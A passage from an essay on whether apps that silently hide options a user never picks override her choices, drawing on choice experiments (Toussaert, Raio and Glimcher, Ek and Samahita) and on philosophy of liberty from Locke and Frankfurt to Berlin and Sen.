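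At p = 5%, that limit is nineteen times c. The user whose temptation cost was 5 could put up with a loss of up to 95 on the evenings when she wanted the clip, far more than the article or the clip is worth to her. For a barely tempted user, with a temptation cost of 0.2, the limit is 3.8. The tired user above loses 6 when the clip is missing, so hiding it would be right if her temptation cost on other evenings were 5 and wrong if it were 0.2.

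| Exposures without a pick | Upper bound on p | Largest tolerable L if c = 5 | Largest tolerable L if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 45 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 5% | 95 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 1% | 495 | 19.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4,995 | 199.8 |

A longer record helps, but it is evidence only about p. The log doesn't contain c or L, and the table shows that c matters as much as the length of the record. An app that guesses c = 5 for a user whose actual c is 0.2 will overstate the tolerable loss by a factor of 25. If she feels no temptation at all, c is zero, and no record, however long, justifies hiding the option on these grounds.

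Even p is not exactly the pick rate. If she gave in to the clip one evening and regretted it, her pick would count against hiding the clip, although she would have been glad not to have the option. The pick rate also misses options that a user would have wanted but overlooked. And c is zero if something equally tempting stays on the screen.

The rule is strictest for options that people rarely need. Suppose an assistant adds a crisis line's phone number to its answers about stress and sleep, and a user has never tapped it. Hardly anyone is tempted to ring a crisis line, so c is zero and the rule does not support hiding the number. Even if the small annoyance of reading past it counts as 0.2, the possible loss is far larger. If L is 10,000, a thousand times what an evening's article is worth, hiding the number would be justified only if p were below about 1 in 50,000. Showing that would take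 about 150,000 exposures without a pick, or about four hundred years at one a day.

The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, but even at L = 1,000 the assistant would need about forty years of daily exposures to justify hiding the crisis line. The assumption that p is constant is also least plausible here, because a user's calm months are little evidence of whether she will need the line in a crisis, and she may only ever need it for one evening.

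### What the app stops learning

Once the app hides the clip, the exposures end and n stays at sixty, so the bound on p applies only to the evenings when the app showed the clip. If the user later comes to want the clip because she changes jobs, falls ill or grows tired of long articles, the log won't show it.

A badly designed app could make this worse by counting evenings instead of the times it showed the clip. After a year it would count 365 evenings without a pick and put the bound at 0.8%, when the evidence still supports only 5%. The decision to hide the clip would then seem better supported every week, even though the user had no chance to pick it.

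If the app keeps showing a clip she will never want, each further evening adds to the evidence and lowers the bound. But if it hides a clip she would have wanted, it gets no further evidence unless it shows the clip again or she searches for it, and search may no longer find it. Her failure to search means little, because she may not know that the clip can still be found.

The app also can't rely on complaints to find out whether users wanted an option it hid. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a computer buyer who is unaware of a certain model and unaware that she is overlooking it. When the shop stops selling that model, she doesn't notice. The users least likely to complain about a missing option are the ones who never saw it, and their record of never picking it was already the weakest evidence that they didn't want it.

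The errors also add up across options. Suppose a feed always contains forty items, each of which the user would pick on 2% of evenings. The chance that a given item goes unpicked for sixty evenings is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. An app that hides every item unpicked for that long would hide about twelve of the forty, which would have accounted for about 30% of her picks. On evenings when she would have picked one of them, she picks something else, so the log records as much reading as before.

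### Unpicked options that change the pick

In the examples so far, except the supermarket, hiding an option the user never picks has not changed her other picks. But hiding an option can change them even when she noticed the option and would never want it.

The best-known case is the *decoy effect*, or attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982. Suppose a shop's recommender shows a $900 laptop that runs for twelve hours on a charge, a $600 laptop that runs for eight, and a $650 laptop that runs for seven. The $650 laptop is cheaper than the $900 one but worse than the $600 one in both price and battery life. Few people would buy it, but its presence can move buyers from the $900 laptop to the $600 one. If the recommender dropped the $650 laptop because nobody picked it, some of those buyers would switch back to the $900 one.

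Whether this leaves them better off depends on why the decoy works. It may give people an easy reason to pick the $600 laptop, which is clearly better than the decoy, and they may judge more soundly without it. Or it may draw their attention to a laptop they would otherwise have overlooked. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that their model can explain the effect in this second way, with a buyer who prefers the $600 laptop all along but considers it only when the decoy is there. Hiding the decoy would then keep her from considering the laptop she likes best. We can't tell from her picks which explanation is right. Under their method, the switch reveals only that she noticed the decoy and prefers the $600 laptop to it.

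Masatlioglu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teppan and Felfernig in which each of two options had its own decoy. People chose as they would have without the decoys. In a case like this, an app that hides unpicked options one at a time could shift a user's choices when it hides the first decoy and shift them back when it hides the second.

Researchers disagree about how dependable the effect is. Masatlioglu and colleagues call it "well-documented and robust" in marketing research, and say it has appeared in choices among gambles, political candidates and medical treatments. Aguiar and colleagues looked for it in their large online experiment and found evidence of it only at the middle level of difficulty. They tested whole populations, so decoys could have swayed some individuals without visibly shifting the total. A designer therefore can't safely assume that hiding an inferior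 option will or won't change what people pick.

A person may also choose differently because of what they infer from the menu. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell an example from Luce and Raiffa (1957). A diner sees steak and fish on the menu and orders fish. The waiter then adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak. He doesn't want frog's legs, but in his experience only good restaurants serve them, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook a steak. If the restaurant dropped frog's legs because he never orders them, he would go back to fish.

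In one example from the philosopher and economist Amartya Sen, a person would take an option she doesn't pick as a warning. A man asks a woman he met a few hours ago to have coffee with him, and she accepts rather than go home. If he had offered her coffee or marijuana, she would have declined both and gone home, because she would have learned something about him from the offer of marijuana. Leaving out the marijuana gets her to accept the coffee only by hiding a fact she would have acted on.

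Hiding options from one user can also mislead her about what is available, a problem that doesn't arise in the restaurant example. Suppose the reading app carries long foreign reports that a user never opens but takes as a sign of a serious publication. If the app hides them from her alone, she may conclude that it has dropped them and trust its other articles less. Her conclusion would be reasonable but false, because she would be treating a list made for her as a sample of everything the app publishes. If she knew that the app tailors the list, she could correct for this.

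In another of Sen's examples, the person learns nothing from the menu. A guest is offered a tray with several pears and one apple, and takes a pear because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. If there were two apples, he would take one and leave the other. Removing the apple he would have left therefore changes what he takes.

All three people break what economists call Chernoff's condition, which says that a person who picks one option over another from a small menu shouldn't switch to the other when more options are added. None of them seems irrational once their reasons are known. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of picks is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

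Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that describing the options more finely can restore consistency, so that taking the last apple and taking an apple when another remains count as different options. But only someone who already knows the guest's manners would know to make that distinction. The reading app's log has the same problem. It records "article" for evenings both before and after the clip disappeared, and whether these are the same pick depends on what the user cared about when she made it.

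## Experiments on people who pay to remove options they resist

A record of picks can't identify a self-control type, but an experimenter can also ask people how they rank menus and what they expect to do. Finding out what they would pick if the tempting option stayed is harder, because people who ask to have an option removed usually get their request. For example, once a casino bans a gambler at his own request, nobody learns whether he would have stayed away without the ban. Toussaert avoided this problem by granting people's requests only some of the time.

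### A story during a dull task

Toussaert's 120 subjects, at New York University, began by writing down something incredible or strange that had happened to them. An assistant chose the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope containing it in front of everyone and looked surprised. Toussaert chose this temptation because subjects couldn't look the story up after leaving the laboratory, whereas they could still surf the web or watch television.

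The subjects then spent up to an hour on a tedious task. They watched a four-digit number that changed every second and typed the last number they had seen whenever a prompt appeared. Five prompts came at random times, and each correct answer earned $2. A subject who read the story during the task lost the chance to earn $2 on one of the prompts.

Before the task, subjects ranked three menus. One gave no access to the story, one let them decide during the task, and one guaranteed them the story. Half the time, a computer ignored the ranking and assigned the menu that let the subject decide. Otherwise, it drew one of the three menus at random, with better odds for those the subject had ranked higher. This gave subjects a reason to rank the menus honestly, but many who wanted no access to the story still had to work with it available.

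Forty-three people (35.8%) ranked no access first, the choice second and the guaranteed story last, as a self-control type would. Another 41 ranked the choice first, which is a preference for flexibility. Only three people (2.5%) ranked no access first and the other two menus equal, as someone with simple present bias would if she expected to give in.

People who don't care which menu they get may still rank one above another, so Toussaert also asked what they would pay to swap a menu for the one they had ranked above it. They could offer up to 50 cents or up to ten extra minutes of the task. Of the 43 self-control types, 25 would pay something to remove the choice, and the average for all 43 was 14 cents. When she reclassified everyone by what they would pay, the share of self-control types fell to 23.3%. The share who ranked no access and the choice equally, and both above the guaranteed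 story, rose from 9.2% to 30%. The share with simple present bias stayed at 2.5%.

A person who indulges at random could also give the self-control ranking, but she would expect to read the story some of the time. Toussaert therefore asked each subject to guess what someone with the same ranking would do, and paid $2 for a correct guess. Only one of the 43 subjects who gave the self-control ranking guessed that such a person would read the story. Their behaviour was consistent with this, as 16 of the 87 subjects who ended up with the choice read the story, but only one of the 27 with the self-control ranking did.

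To check that people hadn't ranked the options at random, Toussaert compares her shares with the 7.7% that each of the 13 possible rankings would get by chance. This test is easy to pass because reading cost money, so most people would rank it low anyway. A harder test uses only the 76 people who gave a ranking without ties and ranked having no access to the story above being guaranteed it. If they had ranked having the choice at random, about 25 would have put it in the middle, but 43 did. When the ranking is based on willingness to pay, 17 would be expected to put it there, and 28 did. (The expected numbers are calculated from her tables.) Even so, the middle is a natural place for a menu that combines something a person likes with something she doesn't, so the payments are better evidence than the rankings.

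### What the people who didn't read had wanted

Seventy-one of the 87 people who had the choice never read the story, and they would look identical in an app's log. Toussaert doesn't break down what they had asked for, but readers can calculate it from the numbers she reports for each type.

| What the 71 had wanted | By ranking | By willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The story removed, although they would resist it (self-control types) | 26 | 15 |
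| To keep the choice, which they put first | 28 | 15 |
| No preference between losing the story and keeping the choice | 7 | 30 |
| Some other ranking | 10 | 11 |

If an app had hidden the story from all 71 because they never opened it, then by the rankings it would have given 26 self-control types what they wanted and taken away what 28 others had put first. By willingness to pay, it would have pleased 15 and displeased 15, and 30 wouldn't have cared. A few people in the last row, four by ranking and five by willingness to pay, would also have welcomed the removal because they liked having the choice least.

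We can infer very little about what someone wanted from the fact that she didn't read the story. Before anyone had a chance to read it, 31% of the 87 participants were self-control types based on their rankings. Among those who didn't read it, the share was 37%. Based on willingness to pay, the shares were 18% and 21%. The differences are small because almost all the self-control types left the story unread, but so did three-quarters of everyone else.

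The table slightly overstates how many people wanted to keep the choice. The draw gave someone who ranked the choice first a 75% chance of getting it, compared with 65% for a self-control type. A rough correction gives about 40 self-control types for every 37 people who wanted flexibility, so the two groups were about the same size.

A longer record would separate some of these people. Of the 33 subjects who ranked the choice first and then got it, five read the story within a single session. If everyone in that group picked a tempting option at that rate each evening, hardly any of them would go sixty evenings without picking it. But some of them may want the option only very rarely, and they could easily go that long. A longer record also wouldn't distinguish self-control types from people who don't care. When classified by willingness to pay, the non-readers included twice as many people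 who don't care as self-control types.

### Whether resisting had a cost

The rankings show that some people would rather not have had the story available. Toussaert also compared task scores to look for signs that having the story available harmed them. The share of subjects who answered all five prompts correctly was 51.7% among the 29 without access and 32.2% among the 87 with the choice.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who wanted the story removed were more likely to have it removed and may also have been more determined to earn the money. When Toussaert controls for each person's odds of getting each menu, the gap is 19.4 percentage points and only marginally significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from her figures, runs from a loss of about 40 points to a gain of about 2. She warns that her study was too small to measure modest differences. The 87 also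 include the 16 who read the story, which could have distracted them from the number on the screen.

Another result makes it more plausible that resisting the story hurt performance. On three of four measures, the drop in perfect scores was significant among people for whom reading would have gone against what they had earlier wanted or expected to do, and smaller and insignificant among the rest. People with that conflict were also more likely to report thinking about the story if they had access to it.

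If the effect is real, we still need to know what kind of loss it was. Subjects with the choice gave 0.4 fewer correct answers on average, which cost them 80 cents in pay. Anyone who foresaw that would have reason to pay for removal even if resisting the story was not unpleasant. Toussaert accepts both lost concentration and the discomfort of facing the temptation as possible explanations. In the reading app, lost concentration would mean that the user takes in less of the article because the clip is on the screen.

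Toussaert also tested whether self-control types would pay to remove the option because they feared giving in. Those who weren't sure they would resist offered an average of 13 cents, about the same as the 15 offered by those who thought they were very unlikely to read the story. Curiosity did predict payment. Those with some interest in the story offered an average of 20 cents, and those with none offered 7. We would expect this pattern from a temptation cost, although the comparisons involve only 43 people.

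The setting probably favoured self-control. The experiment took less than two hours, reading the story had an explicit price, and the story was the only distraction. Toussaert suggests that present bias may matter more where people face long delays and unexpected events, while the strain of resisting temptation may matter more in stable, familiar settings. She mentions a companion study in which people in a weight-loss challenge ranked menus of subsidised lunches. The rankings had a similar distribution, but she didn't observe what people ate, so we can't tell who would have resisted.

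Other experiments have found less demand for removal. Toussaert cites one by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which 59% of people wanted to restrict themselves when it was free, but almost nobody did when it cost 25 cents. She also cites Dean and McNeill, who found no preference for commitment when people chose among menus of work contracts.

### Dieters and tempting food

In *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*, Raio and Glimcher (2021) measured what people would pay to avoid a temptation physically in front of them. They had hungry dieters rate snacks to find one food that tempted each person strongly and one that tempted them only a little. Each dieter received $10 and stated the most they would pay to avoid spending 30 minutes with the tempting food. The experimenters brought the food in, and the dieters bid again every few minutes for half an hour.

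Each bid had a 2% chance of counting. If a participant's bid counted and she won the auction that followed, the experimenters replaced the tempting food with the less tempting one. Most participants' bids never counted, so they stayed with the tempting food for a final half-hour, and Raio and Glimcher recorded whether they ate it.

| Study | Dieters | What was different | Average bid | Ate the food |
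|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Nothing added | $1.57 | 22% |
| 2 | 34 | Eating cost them a $15 bonus | $2.85 | Nobody |
| 3 | 31 | They first held an arm in ice water, to cause stress | $3.38 | 23% |
| 4 | 31 | Both the penalty and the ice water | $2.74 | Nobody |

In a fifth study, a separate group bid to avoid three foods each, for periods of between 1 and 60 minutes. The average bid was $1.16 for a food that tempted them little, $2.99 for a moderately tempting one and $4.96 for a very tempting one. Bids also rose with the length of time. Participants were hungrier than those in the other studies, which may be why they bid more. Oddly, they bid more than a dollar on average to avoid food that hardly tempted them. They may have done so partly because they were handed money and asked for bids, so the $3.80 difference between the most and least tempting foods is a better measure of temptation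 than any single bid.

Raio and Glimcher call these bids the cost of self-control. Dieters may instead have bid part of the money to keep themselves from eating the food, since those who ate it in studies 1 and 3 had bid more than those who didn't. A person with present bias who expects to give in would also bid to prevent it.

Studies 2 and 4 look more favourable to a temptation cost, because nobody ate and people still offered almost $3. But they may have bid partly because they thought they might eat. The penalty raised the average bid by $1.28, which is about what someone would add if they saw an 8.5% risk of losing the $15.

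The higher bids also fit Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, in which removing an option is worth either the temptation cost or the loss from giving in, whichever is smaller. A penalty increases only the loss from giving in, so it raises the bids only of people who would otherwise have eaten. If they were 22% of the group, as in study 1, each would have had to bid almost $6 more. That is possible with $10 to spend, so we can't tell from the bids which explanation is right. Asking people what they expect to do, as Toussaert did, would help.

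Bids in study 3 were more than twice those in study 1, which suggests that stress makes resisting harder. In study 4, the ice water did not raise cortisol, a stress hormone, and bids were no higher than with the penalty alone. A user's temptation cost may therefore change from one evening to the next, and so may the benefit of hiding an option. People who had been dieting longer tended to bid less, although the correlation was weak. Perhaps resisting gets easier with practice, or perhaps only people who find it easy stay on a diet. Either way, the users who have resisted a clip longest may gain least from having it hidden.

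The bids didn't rise during the half-hour with the food. They should have risen if self-control were a limited supply that runs down with use, a theory psychologists call *ego depletion*. Toussaert had cited this theory to support her reading of the task scores, while noting that researchers dispute whether the effect exists and how large it is. A large 2016 replication across many laboratories found almost no effect.

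A temptation cost doesn't depend on depletion, because resisting could be unpleasant the whole time without getting any harder. In *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013) pooled earlier brain-imaging studies and found an anatomical link between self-control and the way the brain registers mental effort as a cost. This link makes a temptation cost more believable but doesn't establish how large it is for a given person and option.

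### Removable YouTube videos

The experiment closest to the reading app is in Ek and Samahita's *Pessimism and Overcommitment* (2022). They had 409 people in the United States copy rows of blurry Greek letters online for 15 minutes, for 50 cents a row. In a second 15-minute round, each row came with ten YouTube videos from categories the person had said interested them. One video played in a pop-up before the row, and thumbnails of all ten appeared below the row. Watching the videos left less time to earn money.

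Between the rounds, people could offer up to $1 to have the videos removed. A higher offer gave a better chance of removal, but never more than one in two. Forty per cent offered something, 27 cents on average. Only 26 people had the videos removed, so Ek and Samahita could observe how the other 383 coped with them.

Of the 383 people, 60 clicked on a video, and about half of those left YouTube again within ten seconds. Only 136 of the 383 had offered any money to have the videos removed, so at least 187 of the 323 who never clicked (58%) would have paid nothing. The figure was higher in an earlier laboratory version in the Czech Republic, where the temptation was a button that opened the internet and ended the paid task. Only four of the 277 people who faced the button pressed it, and at least 71% of the rest would have paid nothing to remove it. Both percentages are calculated from the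 published counts. Nobody could bid to keep the option, so the people who would have paid nothing may have been indifferent to it or may have liked having it.

To test whether people offered the right amount, Ek and Samahita compared each offer with the earnings the person lost when the videos stayed. They counted each lost row as 25 cents because only one of the two rounds would count for pay. By this measure, 19.3% offered too much and 47.8% offered too little. The total loss from offering too little was $30.75 (about 17 cents per person), nearly five times the $6.42 (about 9 cents per person) lost by offering too much.

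The ratio depends on an adjustment that Ek and Samahita hadn't planned in advance. People got better at copying letters between the first round and the second, which hid some of the damage the videos did. Ek and Samahita corrected for this by subtracting 2.65 rows, the average improvement of the 26 people whose videos had disappeared. Without the correction, 29.2% offered too much and 15.9% too little, and the losses from offering too much were slightly larger, at $13.30 against $11.31. Some correction is needed, but 26 people is a small group to base it on, and all of them had offered money. In the Czech experiment, which showed no significant learning effect, 22% offered too much and 5.8% too little.

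These totals also assume that resisting the videos caused no psychological strain, though that strain is what matters for a self-control type. Ek and Samahita point out that including it would increase the losses from offering too little and reduce those from offering too much.

Ek and Samahita do provide some evidence about the effort of resisting. Among the people who faced the videos, 18.8% had offered to pay more to remove them than they expected to lose in earnings, so they may have been paying to avoid that effort. Ek and Samahita also asked how hard it had been to ignore the videos. People who found it easier than expected outnumbered those who found it harder. Taking both earnings and difficulty into account, Ek and Samahita conclude that 17.5% had overestimated how badly the videos would affect them and 24.3% had underestimated it. Those who overestimated the effect had expected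 to do badly with the videos available but did rather well.

In the published version, *Too much commitment?*, Ek and Samahita (2023) still conclude that offering too little commitment is the more serious error. They add that random mistakes alone can't explain this pattern. But some people overestimated their need for commitment, so a request to remove an option doesn't prove that the person needs it removed. A user who asks an app to hide clips may sincerely overestimate how much they would bother her.

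### Requests made by mistake

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give a stronger reason for caution. They offered 1,248 people contracts that bound them to go to the gym more often, with penalties and no financial reward. Many accepted, and they exercised more. But about half the people who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer visits, and it is hard to explain both choices by a self-control problem.

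Carrera and colleagues found that whether people took a contract had little to do with how inconsistent they were over time, or how inconsistent they believed themselves to be. When the researchers made people more aware of their inconsistency, demand for contracts fell. It should have risen if people wanted contracts because they understood their own weakness. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off on balance. Brodeur later confirmed the main results by reanalysing the same study, without testing new people.

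Toussaert's experiment suggests that her self-control types were not making the same kind of mistake. Her subjects could ask to be bound to reading the story, which is similar to the contract for fewer visits. Only five people ranked the guaranteed story first, the choice second and no access last, while the 43 self-control types gave the reverse ranking. People who were just confused would have split more evenly between the two.

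Still, half of her 120 subjects contradicted themselves at least once, either by ranking one menu above another and then refusing to pay anything for it, or by calling two menus equal and then paying for one of them. Refusing to pay isn't strictly an error, since the cheapest swap cost a cent and a person might value the preferred menu by less than that. Of the 60 subjects who never did either, 25 were self-control types. Even if only these consistent subjects are counted, self-control types make up 20.8% of the whole sample.

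Gym contracts are also an indirect test of the theory, because they penalize staying at home but leave it available as an option, whereas an app would normally hide an option without fining anyone. The results of Carrera and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about requests in general, but they don't show that resisting temptation takes no effort.

Some findings support opposite conclusions depending on the theory used to interpret them. Ek and Samahita cite a study by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor in which people who already went to the gym often were more likely to ask for a commitment to go, and one by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger in which people who committed to healthy groceries were less likely to swap them for unhealthy items. If a commitment is only worth having when it changes what a person does, these people made a mistake. Toussaert cites the same work as consistent with her own finding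 that the people most confident of resisting offered the most to have the tempting option removed. If resisting takes effort, they had something to gain. Data on who asks for a commitment can't settle which view is right without a separate measure of how hard those people found it to resist.

Asking people more than once would at least reveal careless requests. Suchy and Toussaert (2024) have published a plan to do this on a food-ordering platform. They will ask people which meals they want on the menu, using rankings, prices and simple pairwise choices, and will ask every question twice. If the answers change between occasions or methods, some of the demand for smaller menus probably results from how researchers ask.

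### Other reasons to want a smaller menu

Even a considered and consistent request to remove an option needn't come from temptation. Toussaert mentions *choice overload*, the idea that having many options can make people worse off, which the psychologist Barry Schwartz popularised in *The Paradox of Choice*. Choice overload can hardly explain her results, because her largest menu had only two options. It also doesn't explain why Raio and Glimcher's dieters bid more to avoid a more tempting snack, because there was only ever one snack. It could have played some part in the YouTube experiment, where ten thumbnails accompanied every row. It may matter a good deal in a crowded feed, and if it does, an app could help by removing almost anything, including items that nobody finds tempting.

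A person may also prefer having only the story to having the choice because she would feel guilty reading it when she could have worked. Toussaert took this pattern from a model by Igor Kopylov. Eight of her subjects fitted it by ranking and ten by willingness to pay, about as many as would be expected by chance. If an app took a request to hide the clip as a sign of guilt, this would imply that removing the article instead would also help the user, because she could then watch the clip without feeling guilty.

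Ek and Samahita consider how self-image could give people a reason to remove a temptation or to keep it. Someone who watches a video when she should be working may think less of herself, and so want it gone. But someone who resists may feel proud, and she also learns that she can resist. They expect that resisting unaided does more for a person's confidence than having the temptation removed. If so, a user who has ignored the clip for sixty evenings would lose a small source of satisfaction when the app hid it.

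People also avoid options that would change what they pick. In *Giving as a Self-Control Problem*, Figueroa, Mol and colleagues (2025) let 1,400 people online watch or skip a video before deciding how much to give to charity. An emotional video made people give more, but they skipped it more often than an unemotional one. Figueroa and colleagues find evidence that some skipped it deliberately, to keep a passing emotion from determining how much they gave.

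## Whether a choice is overridden when the pick stays the same

Suppose the reading app is right about one of its users. She noticed the clip every evening, she will never want it, and after the app removes it without telling her she reads exactly what she would have read anyway. The case for saying that the app has overridden nothing then takes three steps:

1. An app overrides a person's choice only if she ends up with something other than what she would have picked.
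2. When an app removes an option she never picks, she ends up with what she would have picked.
3. So the app has overridden nothing.

The second step can fail, as it did for the diner who ordered steak only because frog's legs were on the menu. Here we assume it holds, so only the first step is left to examine. We call this step the *outcome test* because it depends only on what the user ends up with.

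The test dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when Thomas Hobbes and Bishop John Bramhall argued about a man deciding whether to play tennis, unaware that someone has shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that "it is no impediment to him that the door is shut" until he wants to play (Pettit 2009, *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, notes to a Cambridge lecture). By the same reasoning, hiding the clip takes nothing from a reader who never wants it.

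### A locked room and an intervener who never acts

John Locke gave a different answer about a similar man. In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he imagines a man who is carried, asleep, into a room and locked in with someone he has longed to see. The man wakes, is glad of the company, and stays. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that he stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to leaving. But Locke says the man is not at liberty, because liberty is the power to do or not do a thing, as one prefers, and he could not have left. Locke says the same of a paralysed man who would rather sit still than move.

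On Locke's account, the app's user still reads voluntarily. She also keeps her liberty over reading, since she can always close the app, and loses only the liberty to watch the clip. The outcome test doesn't measure liberty because it is based on whether she got what she preferred, which is how Locke judges voluntariness.

Her position is worse than the prisoner's in one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) distinguishes the prisoner's staying, which he could not avoid, from his decision to stay, which he could. He might have decided to leave, tried the door and found it locked. A user who has forgotten the clip, or assumes the publisher dropped it, has nothing to select that would show her it is hidden.

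The twentieth-century case that seems to help the app most comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) rejected the widely accepted principle that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform some action and will force the decision if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, whose readiness to intervene did not influence him.

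Frankfurt's conclusion that losing an alternative leaves responsibility intact is about whether we may praise or blame Jones. It doesn't show that Jones's choice is intact as well, or that Black treated him acceptably. The University of Notre Dame's teaching handout *A counterexample to the no choice principle?* quotes the case and then raises the separate question of whether Jones acted freely. It points out that Jones had no choice about Black's plan or about what would follow from it.

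The app also differs from Black in that it intervened. An app built like Black would leave the clip on the screen and replace it with the article only if the user's thumb moved towards it. Since she never reaches for the clip, the app would never replace it, and her evenings would go as before. She would also gain nothing, because she would still believe the clip was available and find it just as hard to resist. This design satisfies the outcome test while giving the app complete control over whether she ever watches a clip, and it would be strange to say that nothing about her choices had changed.

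Some philosophers still think Frankfurt's cases are too far-fetched to teach us anything about ordinary responsibility. The Stanford entry answers with the example of a driving school's car that has dual controls. The learner steers right, as the instructor wants, but if she had steered any other way, he would have turned the car right himself. Others argue that people in these cases keep a general ability to do otherwise, just as someone stranded miles from any car still knows how to drive. Even if we grant the app's defender all of these points, and Frankfurt is right about responsibility, the outcome test doesn't follow.

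Hiding the clip does change what the user can take credit for. She used to read the article and resist the clip, and now she only reads the article. Defenders of the older principle consider people who could not have acted differently at the time, such as Luther, who said he could do no other. They trace the act to earlier choices that formed the person's character. A user who asked on Sunday for an app without clips can trace her week of reading to that request. If the app removed the clip without being asked, she can trace her reading only to the evenings when the clip was still there to resist.

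### Berlin's closed doors

Locke's distinction doesn't explain why anyone should care about a liberty she would never use, which Isaiah Berlin tried to explain. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1959) defines political liberty in the negative sense as the absence of interference by other people. He later compared its extent to the number of doors open to a person, how open they are and what they lead to, so her liberty also depends on doors she never tries. Pettit extends the metaphor, saying that one can close a door by locking it, jamming it or concealing that it exists. On his reading, hiding a clip that the user doesn't know about closes a door even if she could still find the clip by searching, unless she gave permission for the concealment.

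Berlin's first argument concerns a prisoner. If freedom were only the absence of frustration, a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave, without anyone unlocking the cell. Pettit puts the disagreement in terms of probabilities. For Hobbes, a person is freer the lower this sum is:

P(A) × P(interference if A) + P(B) × P(interference if B)

Let A be the article and B the clip. Suppose a user would pick the clip one evening in five and the article otherwise, and the app always blocks the clip but never the article. The overall probability of interference is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If she stops wanting clips, P(B) falls to zero and so does the overall probability, although the app still blocks the clip. Berlin requires P(interference if A) and P(interference if B) each to be low, and P(interference if B) is still 1.

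This argument refutes Hobbes's view but doesn't quite show that the app overrides its user's choice. The outcome test can be kept if it is amended to compare what a person ends up with to what she would have picked if no options had been closed. The prisoner would have left before he learned to like his cell, so under the amended test his choice was overridden. The user's choice still wasn't, because she ignored the clip when it was available. But if she stopped caring about clips only after months without them, the app can't be defended on the grounds that she doesn't miss them now.

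For a user who never cared, Berlin has to rely on his second argument, which is about value. He thinks a free person has an area where she is her own master and doesn't have to answer to anyone for what she does. In the reading app, this would mean that she doesn't have to justify keeping a clip she never watches. Someone who sees no value in such an area, or who thinks a feed is too trivial to belong in it, can reject the argument without contradicting herself.

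Berlin distinguished negative liberty from positive liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that negative liberty is about how many doors are open, while positive liberty is more about going through the right doors for the right reasons. A person in the grip of a passion she would rather be rid of lacks positive liberty. This gives some support to removing clips for a user who keeps watching them against her own wishes, but much less for a user who always resists them, because she already makes the right choice every evening. Removing the clips makes that choice easier, which adds more to her comfort than to her self-mastery.

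### Counting the options

Economists have tried to measure freedom of choice directly, without first asking what the person wants. Ryan (2012) sets out the method in lecture slides. One ranks menus by how much freedom of opportunity they offer, lays down axioms that such a ranking should satisfy, and works out which rules for ranking menus fit them. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu did this in 1990 with three axioms:

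- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them involves any choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus never changes which offers more freedom.

Only one ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks menus by how many options they contain. By the first axiom, a menu with only the article ties with a menu with only the clip. By the third, they still tie after a quiz is added to both. Swapping one option at a time in this way can turn any pair of options into any other pair, so all pairs tie, and the same reasoning shows that larger menus of equal size tie. By the second axiom, two options are better than one. Adding another option to both menus then makes three better than two, and repeating this step shows that a menu with more options always ranks higher.

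On this measure, the app cut the user's freedom from two to one, even though she never picked the clip. The clip counts even if there is no chance she will ever want it, whereas in Kreps's model of preference for flexibility, an extra option has value only if she might want it later.

But the counting rule gives the article the same weight as the clip. Under the rule, she would also be as free as before if an app replaced the clip with a broken link. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the rule naive, and they questioned the third axiom because it ignores how similar options are. A red car adds little for someone who can already travel by blue car, but it gives someone who could only take the train a real alternative.

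Sen objected to the first axiom and to measuring freedom without asking what people value. He found it odd to say that a person choosing among three options she regards as bad, awful and gruesome is as free as one choosing among three she regards as good, excellent and superb. Taken alone, this objection might seem to bring back the outcome test. If freedom depends on what a person values, perhaps only her favourite option matters, and she loses nothing when the others are removed.

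Sen didn't draw that conclusion. His best-known example is of two people who eat nothing, one because she is fasting and the other because he has no food. If someone emptied the first person's kitchen, she would still eat nothing, but she would no longer be turning food down, which is part of what fasting is. However, the example supports keeping an unpicked option only where refusing it means something to the person, and few people who read an article in the evening do so to refuse a clip.

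In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested a middle position that counts an option only if a reasonable person might pick it. Broken links then don't count, but the clip does, because plenty of reasonable people enjoy clips. The counting rule's problem with worthless options is therefore no reason to accept the outcome test, since one can ignore those options and still hold that this user has lost something that counts.

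### Opportunity, and the power to close doors

In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) later proposed a standard for judging economic arrangements that does not require people to have coherent preferences. Under this standard, it is good for people to have more opportunity to get whatever they might turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent or considered. He describes a responsible person as one who treats her past and future actions as her own, even if they are not what she now wishes they were.

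The removal fails this standard because it takes an opportunity away and adds none. The user who asks on Sunday for the clip to be removed is a harder case for Sugden's view. A setting that lets her ask for this gives her an extra opportunity on Sunday but leaves her with one fewer on Tuesday. If she must regard Tuesday's pick as her own whatever it is, it is hard to see why Sunday's wish should restrict it. The self-control type would answer that her Tuesday pick was never in doubt and that she wants relief from the effort of making it. That relief does not count as a benefit under a standard based only on opportunities.

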